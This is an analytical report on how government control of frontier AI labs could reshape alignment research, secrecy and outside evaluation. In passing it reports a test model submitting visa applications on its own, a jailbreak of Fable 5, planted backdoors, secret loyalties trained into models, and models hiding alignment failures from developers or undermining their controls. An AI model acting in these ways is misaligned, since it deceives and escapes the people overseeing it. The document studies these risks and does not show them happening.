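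Many results will be minor or lead nowhere, so good reviewers would concentrate on checking those that could change a decision about a release. A hundred well-chosen checks might protect a project better than 200 random ones. But choosing which results to check takes the same judgement as checking them, so a team that had lost its most experienced reviewers would probably make worse choices as well as check fewer results.

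### Would automation make people matter less?

One view is that automation will make staff continuity less important, because a state that seized a model's weights would also get the skills the model had learned. These would include the kind of tacit knowledge that people take with them when they leave. The state could then run as many copies of the model as its computers allowed.

Some evidence from inside OpenAI supports this. Several teams there held sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, a typical way for know-how to pass from person to person. OpenAI reported that attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to AI agents, and that one team stopped holding its sessions. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Agents also leave better records of the work,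 since their logs can record each failed attempt that a busy person would never have written up.

The opposite view is that continuity will matter more, because fewer people will hold the judgement that the project still needs. Three resignations remove a twentieth of those people if there are 60 of them, but half if there are six. Automation can also prevent junior researchers from becoming experts. They learn what a suspicious result looks like partly by producing bad ones and having a colleague find the mistake, and they get less of that practice when agents run the experiments.

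jhallard leaves the question open. The last 50 people in the building may have judgement that no machine can replace, or the number of irreplaceable people may keep shrinking faster than anyone expects. The answer could also differ from one part of the lab to another. Where a test can show whether the work succeeded, as with much of the research that makes models more capable, AI systems can replace departed staff as soon as they pass it. For alignment research, somebody has to decide whether the test itself deserves to be trusted, and in late 2026 the labs still leave that decision to people.

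A takeover at this stage could therefore set back alignment work more than model development, even if every team lost the same share of its staff. Agents could do much of the work of building the next model, so it would be finished nearly on time. The alignment team would have too few people who could judge which of its many results about that model were true.

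## How national security goals could reorder safety research

An alignment team could keep all its members through a takeover and still end up doing different research. The new owner would decide how much money and compute the team got, what it could spend them on, and who read its reports. A security agency would base those decisions on its own goals, and some kinds of alignment research serve those goals much better than others.

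### How a new owner changes a team's work

A government agency can redirect alignment research by changing how compute is allocated, without banning any of it. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute a year on alignment, 40 on problems that a security agency would also want solved and 60 on other alignment work. The agency takes over, doubles the total to 200, and reserves 85% of it for its own priorities. The other work now gets 30 units, half of what it had before, even though officials could accurately say that they had doubled the compute for alignment research. To keep the other work at 60 units, the agency would have to leave 30% of the new total unreserved.

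Reporting lines affect which warnings reach someone who can act on them. In a private lab, the head of alignment may be able to speak directly to the chief executive. In a government project, the same person might report to a programme manager with a delivery date, who reports to an agency head, who answers to the White House. The programme manager or the agency head could decide that a warning was too uncertain to pass on.

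The new owner would also judge success differently. A company wants a model that customers will pay for and that does not embarrass it, while an intelligence agency may want one that finds flaws in foreign software, follows instructions and is hard to steal. Alignment researchers can help with all of this, but the work could leave them no time to study whether the model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored.

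Even a private lab can reassign staff over worries about misuse. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic transferred people from various teams to double the number working on safeguards against cyberattacks and other misuse, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### Gladstone's aims for a national project

Harris and Harris's study for Gladstone AI is unusually explicit about what an American project should aim for. No government has adopted it, but it shows how people who see AI mainly as a security problem might set priorities.

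Harris and Harris say a key objective is to develop "AI-powered denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilize its strategic position, but they redacted the details. In military usage, denial generally means preventing an opponent from doing or using something. Harris and Harris also want the project to work from the start with counterintelligence operations that disrupt rival projects, and to make quick offensive use of any new capability that gains time.

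Harris and Harris accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task, may be impossible to control, and they accuse private labs of cutting corners on the problem. The project they propose would assess the best control techniques and use the results to decide which capabilities to develop, and when. That would give alignment researchers some influence over what the project built. But they also believe that Chinese labs are serious competitors, so officials would have to weigh the researchers' advice against the need for speed.

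They argue that a denial capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably or has serious side effects. This gives officials a practical reason to fund alignment research, but it could also narrow the kinds of research they fund. A model that carries out every operation as ordered but would resist being replaced by a successor might pass every readiness test, and officials under pressure to move fast might see little reason to keep testing.

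### Which research a security agency would favour

The sorting below is an inference from Gladstone's aims, the tasks the Commerce Department gave its AI testing centre in 2025, and the ordinary work of security agencies. No agency is known to have ranked alignment research this way.

| Research | Likely fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making models reliable in unfamiliar conditions | Strong | Commanders need to know what a system will do |
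| Resisting tampering and attempts to bypass safeguards | Strong | Adversaries will attack the model |
| Detecting sabotage and hidden backdoors | Strong | It resembles counterintelligence |
| Monitoring AI agents at work | Strong | It resembles watching for disloyal employees |
| Interpretability | Mixed | It could expose a backdoor, but may take years to pay off |
| Training models to refuse harmful orders | Weak | Officials may regard a refusal as a malfunction |
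| Publishing test results and methods | Weak | Rivals can read them |
| Theory about much more capable future systems | Weak | It produces nothing that an agency can use soon |

In 2019 IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, started a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model and can later trigger. Alignment researchers can use many of the same methods to look for deceptive goals that a model picked up in training. But an agency looking for backdoors suspects an enemy rather than the lab's own training process, so it might pay for excellent detection tools and use them mostly on foreign models.

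Research on refusal is harder to classify than it appears in the table. An agency would keep funding some of this work because it would want a model to refuse a stranger who asked for help making a pathogen, but it would object when the model refused one of its own officers.

Alignment theory might also do better than its place in the table suggests. The NSA has long employed many mathematicians, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, regularly funds work that may not be useful for a decade. A wealthy agency with patient managers could support theory more generously than a company that has to sell products. Theory would be most at risk in a project whose leaders believed they were only a few months ahead of China.

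Trump's Super Intelligence Force offers mixed evidence of what security officials care about. Stan reported that its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, so officials paid attention to a model's own misbehaviour. The task force is also commissioning a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability" alongside cyberattacks and biological threats. But it gave the job of building an incident reporting system to Emil Michael, the defence official who had negotiated with Anthropic over military use, and the incidents Stan lists are mostly security failures, such as breaches and hacks.

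### The American institute drops "safety"

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. The institute tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

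CAISI's new tasks were mostly about security, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and would lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American and foreign systems and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. It would also look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but the statement mentions these only in connection with adversaries' systems.

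People disagreed about how much had changed. An early draft of the announcement called the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and kept its responsibilities largely the same (Axios, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the final version as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. MacKenzie was right that the testing would continue. But the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao, because alignment researchers worry about some dangers that nobody can demonstrate until a model is capable enough to cause them.

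The centre's funding did not grow with its task list. Congress had provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, and in November 2026 the centre still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Changes in leadership are better documented than total staff numbers. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

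The centre also became less independent and less open. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). The government later renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would alter or suppress findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money.

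The centre has stopped publishing its results, but some of its work is still public. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft methods for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI, so outsiders can still read how the centre thinks models should be tested. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to abolish the centre.

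### The British institute's alignment fund

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

The institute grew after the change. The government launched its predecessor in 2023 with an initial £100 million, meant to last more than a year. By 2025 the institute was receiving about £66 million a year. Its technical staff grew from roughly 30 in spring 2024 to more than 100 by late 2025. Most of that growth was probably planned before Kyle changed the name.

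The institute's alignment work grew too. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI and other companies had helped raise the fund to £27 million, and it had chosen its first 60 projects. It pays for theoretical work in fields such as computational complexity and game theory, which the table above lists among the research least likely to appeal to a security agency.

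A government can therefore put "security" in an institute's name and still spend more on long-range alignment research. But the British institute belongs to the civilian science department, runs no weapons programme and does not have to build a frontier model before China does. It shows what a state can fund when it is under little pressure to use the results quickly. An agency that took over a lab during a crisis would be under much more pressure.

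### Fable 5 and who decides that a model is safe

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the Fable 5 restriction of June 2026 as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

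Two days after the launch, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take it down. The order requiring a licence for any foreign user arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

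Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and they were angry at how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Cairo Review thought this was unlikely to be the main motive. The NSA had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic added about 50 organizations to the approved list for Mythos access.

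Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had given it no written details, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts.

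Some outsiders took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the export laws were not designed for models that people use over the internet.

The two sides settled the dispute without agreeing about the danger. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which other officials had considered too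 weak to leave in public use. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic and the officials applied different tests. Anthropic asked whether Fable gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Officials reportedly insisted at one point on safeguards that nobody could bypass. An administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, which would check that the government's security systems were ready for it. A release could then depend on how quickly agencies repaired their networks, which an alignment team cannot influence.

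All three tests were about what people might do with the model, so none would show whether it deceived its developers or pursued its own aims. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He seems to have meant agreement among agencies, which has little to do with alignment research.

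Under the settlement, Anthropic also promised to create teams for "shared government priorities", set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research, and lend technical staff to government evaluators. Some of this could improve alignment research, since outside testers often lack compute. But Anthropic would use those resources partly according to government priorities, and the government secured these commitments without buying shares or passing a law.

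### Whom a state-run model would obey

Frontier developers publish principles for whose instructions their models should follow and what the models should refuse. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, for example, tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It covers general-use Claude models, and Anthropic also makes some specialized models that do not fully fit it.

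A government that took over the lab could keep the developer's principles for the model, tell the model to follow the law, or tell it to obey its commander. The advantage of keeping the principles is that researchers have trained and tested models on them and outsiders can read them. But unelected company employees wrote them. The Cairo Review sets out the military's objection that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful use.

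Following the law is difficult for a model to apply as a rule, though it sounds like a fair compromise. Judges can hear both sides and take months to decide whether a surveillance programme is legal, while a model might have seconds and only the information its operator had given it. The law may also be out of date, as Amodei argued about AI surveillance in the dispute with the Pentagon.

The simplest rule for a military model is to obey its commander, and officers have good reasons to want that. A model that judged its orders might refuse a legal one in an emergency, and an enemy might trick it into refusing with false evidence that the target was a hospital. But American service members must refuse clearly illegal orders, so a commander planning a crime needs many people to go along with it. A model that always obeyed would let that commander commit the crime without their cooperation.

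The developers of a military model could train it to act more like a conscientious soldier, who presumes that orders are lawful but refuses plainly criminal ones and reports them to someone outside the chain of command. That would require much research on when and how models should refuse, which a security agency might be reluctant to fund.

Harris and Harris want safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence unchecked. But while American nuclear rules make it hard for a rogue officer to launch a weapon, they let the president order a launch without anyone else's consent. Copying that system would therefore protect the public less well against a disloyal president than against a disloyal technician.

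### Secret loyalties and elected governments

A model could also appear to serve its official users while covertly working for somebody else, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar call a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A chief executive, a senior official or a foreign spy might train such a loyalty into a model. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the military might depend on all of these models before anyone noticed.

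Supporters of state control reply that an elected government is more accountable than a chief executive. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off a project's money, and courts can stop illegal orders. The public has no such power over the head of a private lab. This argument is strongest where one founder dominates a company, because that founder might need to persuade only a few engineers.

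The same argument is weaker for a secret project that only a handful of officials understand. Voters cannot punish misconduct they never hear about, and the next election may be years away. A private company also has to answer to outsiders, since the government can investigate it and customers can go to a competitor, but after a takeover the government would be investigating itself.

Government ownership would also affect which secret loyalties the alignment team looked for. An agency would eagerly fund a search for signs that a model served China or the lab's former chief executive. But a researcher who wanted to check whether the model served the agency's own director would need that director's permission, or protection from someone more powerful.

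### What would survive of company safety policies and trusts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that describes dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger controls for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, with biological or chemical weapons, or with improving AI itself. The companies can rewrite these policies, and so could a government that took over a lab.

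Officials would probably keep the tests for dangerous abilities, because they too want to know whether a model can hack into a power station's systems. Under a company's policy, a dangerous hacking ability is a reason to delay a release until the safeguards are better, but an agency that wanted a hacking tool could take the same result as a sign that the model was ready to use.

Some of the companies' promises have legal force. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But states generally cannot regulate the federal government without Congress's consent, so a federally owned lab might escape the requirement. A private lab working under federal direction would have a weaker claim to be exempt. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

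Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's mission from its investors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the board. If the government bought the whole company, it could abolish the trust or appoint the trustees itself. If it merged the lab into a national project, the trust might still legally exist, but the board it elected would have no frontier models to oversee. If the government instead gave the company binding orders, the trustees would keep all their formal powers. The board could still appoint managers and argue with officials, but it could not overrule a valid order.

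The trust and the board would still matter in that last case because they could take the government to court. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon because it had its own directors, lawyers and money. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, the same officials would have controlled both sides of the dispute, and the company's alignment researchers would have needed someone else to bring the case.

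## How secrecy would cut a project off from outside researchers and auditors

Outsiders can check a frontier lab's work today by reading its papers, using its released models and talking to people who have worked there. A government that classified the work would end most of this access at once, even if it left the alignment team's budget and tasks unchanged. The harm would depend on how much useful research outsiders do and how much the labs already hide from them.

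### Levels and compartments

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much they think its disclosure would harm national security. Under Executive Order 13526, they can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. This prevents them from classifying most of a private lab's research, and a takeover would remove that obstacle. Officials may not classify something merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely tell when they break this rule.

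To read classified information, a person needs a clearance at the right level and must also need the information for a particular job. To limit how much one spy can steal, officials put the most sensitive material into compartments, which only people on an approved list may enter. An AI project might keep its training methods in one compartment and its models' hacking abilities in another. This would divide the alignment team. An interpretability researcher who found a strange pattern inside a model might be unable to ask the colleague who chose the training data whether the data explained it.

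METR has experienced a mild version of this. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could redact what they had shared, so for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, recalls that many new considerations came up as soon as the group could talk to more peers. The group had signed confidentiality terms with the four companies, whereas classification could keep a project's evidence within a small group for years.

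### What outsiders would stop receiving

The project's researchers could still write papers, but only for readers with clearances. People given access to compartmented information also agree to submit their writing on related subjects for government review, even after they leave. The public would no longer get system cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model's tests and known faults. Academics could not use the newest model unless the government released some version of it.

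Secrecy would deprive rival labs of a source of ideas and the project of some of its best-informed critics. Many researchers at competing companies have told Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) that they read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems such as monitoring. They rely on public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Even now, these documents often leave out details that another lab would need to repeat the work.

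AI researchers also carry knowledge between universities and companies when they change jobs, which they do often. Someone who left a classified project for a university could not warn new colleagues that a promising training method had failed on the project. Those colleagues might spend a year discovering the failure themselves, or never discover it if it appeared only in models larger than theirs.

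### How much alignment work outsiders do

Two surveys allow a rough estimate of how much published AI safety research comes from outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looked for papers on safe AI development from those three labs between January 2022 and July 2024, and found fewer than 100, or about three a month. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025, or about 19 a month. Dividing the first rate by the second puts the three labs' share at about a sixth.

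That fraction could be too high or too low. The larger collection includes some papers from Meta and Microsoft and covers subjects such as bias that many people would not call alignment. But it leaves out most of the world's universities and the non-profits that specialize in alignment. The labs also leave some research unpublished, either to keep it from competitors or because nobody wants to write the paper. Outsiders therefore probably write most of the papers on alignment but do a smaller share of the research than their share of the papers suggests.

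Company papers have far more influence than academic ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that, after allowing for subject, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with at most 1% or 2% for an academic paper. Citations partly reflect a famous name, but also access to models that other people want to understand. By 2024 industry produced 90% of notable AI models, according to a count in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

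No survey shows how many outside papers depend on what the labs disclose, but the type of research gives some idea. Theorists like those Britain's Alignment Project funds need little from a lab. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, which they can download for some models but not for the leading American ones. Researchers who study how the newest models behave depend entirely on the labs.

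Much outside research would continue if the project were classified, but it might become less relevant. In discussions of a possible AI Manhattan Project, people on alignment forums have argued that outsiders would no longer know which methods the project was using, so only research done inside it would clearly apply to its models. The labs already hide many of their methods, but their system cards and reports contain hints about them.

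For example, some safety researchers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes in English before it answers. A different design might let the model reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. Cotra reports that METR asked the four companies in its early 2026 study whether they used such designs, and all four said they did not. This gave outside researchers who work on monitoring written reasoning some assurance that their work still mattered. If a classified project adopted the new design, they could spend years improving a monitor for a kind of model the project no longer built.

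### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that the leaders of an AGI project would want to keep new capabilities secret for longer than labs do now. Kokotajlo defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo estimates that labs already wait roughly three to nine months before announcing a new capability. An AGI project's leaders would want to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and officials who might shut them down. Secrecy would also be easier than in earlier projects, since AI systems would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

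In a secret project, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo expects officials to bring in few outside experts, because each one might leak. Most alignment failures would be harmless enough to find and fix, but some would lead a system to hide them from its developers, and one of those could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the small group believes is aligned. Even if the system were aligned, the group controlling it might use it to seize power.

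Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he feared it would intensify the race to build AGI. He now thinks rivals will race almost as hard either way and that China will learn the important facts through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from most of Congress. He wants labs to publish their internal models' test scores once these pass a threshold, along with a safety case, the evidence and reasoning for believing that a model is safe. Employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use, though nobody outside would get the weights. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that the same few people would still make the decisions.

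The forecast of a few dozen people is a guess, but the bottleneck it describes is real. The lab in the earlier example, with 1,000 alignment results a week, was short of people who could judge them, and 10,000 outsiders would include many who could. They would be less help with problems that show up only in a model's internal workings, because monitored access would not reveal those workings. The point about spying overlooks domestic competitors. American companies probably know less about one another than Chinese intelligence knows about them, so disclosure could speed up a competitor at home. A project that had absorbed all its domestic competitors could no longer use this to justify secrecy.

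### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs used to show outside evaluators a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wanted evaluators to work inside the labs. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage while only the lab's own staff were using it.

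In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had brought in six METR employees. They have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, such as trade secrets, and it decides what belongs in each. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

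Evaluators with deeper access can see more that they are not allowed to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic removed nothing from their review. METR had much deeper access for its study of Anthropic's research speed-up, but the company redacted most of the key evidence, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

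The evaluators could still disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or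 their successors. The six cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

The fourth group, the non-profit Transluce, agreed to six weeks of work from early December on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and cheating. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

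Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the limit most relevant to a takeover, because a classified project might have only internal models.

### Keeping evaluators in a classified project

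A government could keep these evaluators if it started early. They would need clearances, access to every compartment relevant to their questions, and computers inside the secure site. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators achieve little if they lack sufficient access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Even if officials granted the access, they might find it easy to ignore a report that nobody else could read.

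Publication would be the hardest part to preserve. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all tell the public when a lab's redactions affected their conclusions, so readers know that something is missing. Officials could classify even that warning. Evaluators would also be much more cautious about borderline cases, because they would risk prison for revealing classified information rather than a lawsuit for breaking an agreement with a company.

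The government could reduce the problem by promising in advance to release an unclassified statement of each conclusion, what access officials refused, and whether the missing evidence mattered. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence. Such terms would be much easier to agree on while the labs were still private.

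### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

For most of history, two people exchanging secret messages first had to share a secret key, and governments spent heavily on delivering keys safely. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. But Ellis could not find a mathematical operation that was easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse without the unlocking key.

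In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a method of public-key encryption. It relied on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers somebody had multiplied together. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret and apparently made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

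American academics, unaware of the British work, repeated it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method for agreeing on keys in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman developed RSA, a more general version of Cocks's system. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

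Secrecy therefore led talented people to solve the same problems twice, about two to six years apart. The public work also went much further. Diffie and Hellman saw that the same mathematics could produce a digital signature, which proves who sent a message, but the GCHQ papers released in 1997 do not describe one. Outsiders also tried to break the systems that academics published. Ralph Merkle and Hellman proposed a rival system in 1978, and Shamir broke its basic form in 1982. Businesses came to trust RSA partly because it survived similar attacks, though it needed longer keys as people got better at factoring.

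Secret research can be good research. In this case, three people at GCHQ found the central ideas before the universities did. Government cryptographers were also ahead on differential cryptanalysis, a powerful form of attack. IBM and the NSA knew about it in the 1970s, and IBM designed a public encryption standard to resist it, but academics didn't publish it until around 1990. Open publication also gave criminals and foreign governments encryption that was very hard to break, as intelligence agencies had feared.

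An AI model is also harder for outsiders to study than a cipher. Diffie and Hellman could rediscover GCHQ's work because they needed only mathematics, but academics can't work out how a secret model behaves by reasoning alone, and few could afford to train a similar one. A delay of a few years did little harm in cryptography because almost nobody depended on the secret version. With AI, a government might already be using a flawed system by the time outsiders found the same flaw in a model of their own.

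### Compared with what the labs hide now

No frontier lab practises full openness, so it is not the realistic alternative to a classified project. Cotra favours something close to full openness, but concedes that it would wipe out valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China. Some secrets also deserve protection on safety grounds, because one carelessly published paper could reveal a valuable training method to every developer in the world, including those with no alignment team.

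People with clearances can also review secret work well. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the American government on classified subjects since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and agreed that it would last at least 100 years in most types of warhead. The government published a short unclassified version of the review, which gave members of Congress a reason to question plans for a large new plutonium plant. But JASON was reviewing a slow process that the laboratories had studied for years, while reviewers of an AI project might have to judge a new model every few weeks.

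| | Frontier lab in late 2026 | Classified project, unless officials made exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to withhold | Managers and company lawyers | Government officials |
| Usual risk for someone who reveals it | Dismissal or a lawsuit | Prosecution |
| When academics can use a new model | Usually on release | Possibly never |
| Who can evaluate it from inside | People the lab approves | People with clearances and access to the compartment |
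| Whether evaluators can say that redactions mattered | Yes, under the main 2026 agreements | Only if officials agree |

The labs' secrecy is already a serious obstacle for outside researchers. In its early 2026 study, METR had to justify every question by its connection to misalignment, and could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. A merged national project might be more open in one respect, because an alignment researcher from Google could see how OpenAI trained its models if officials put researchers from both labs in the same security compartment.

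Companies cannot keep everything secret for long, because they have to release models to earn money, and millions of users then find faults that the lab missed. A state project could use a model for years without releasing it. Even if it sold a civilian version and learned from users' complaints, those users would not see how the secret version behaved with different instructions and fewer safeguards.

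## The argument that one national project would have more time for safety

An alignment team could lose colleagues, outside critics and months of work in a takeover. Some people accept this and still want a single national project, because they think competing labs will never take enough time to make a very powerful model safe.

Proponents argue that competition makes every lab test its models less than it would if it were alone, because a lab that spends three extra months testing may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that doesn't. If the government merged the labs, they say, a delay would no longer give a domestic rival the lead. The merged project would also have all of the labs' chips and the best of their methods, so it should move further ahead of China. It could then stop training for a while, put its people and computers to work on alignment, and still finish first.

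The argument depends on the project's safety margin, the part of its lead that it can use for safety work before a rival overtakes it. Merging the labs widens this margin only if domestic competitors were limiting it. Even then, the project's leaders would have to use the extra time for safety work.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI work between late 2026 and 2028. Lab researchers might not become government employees, since the project could be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state, or a contractor relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure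 site.

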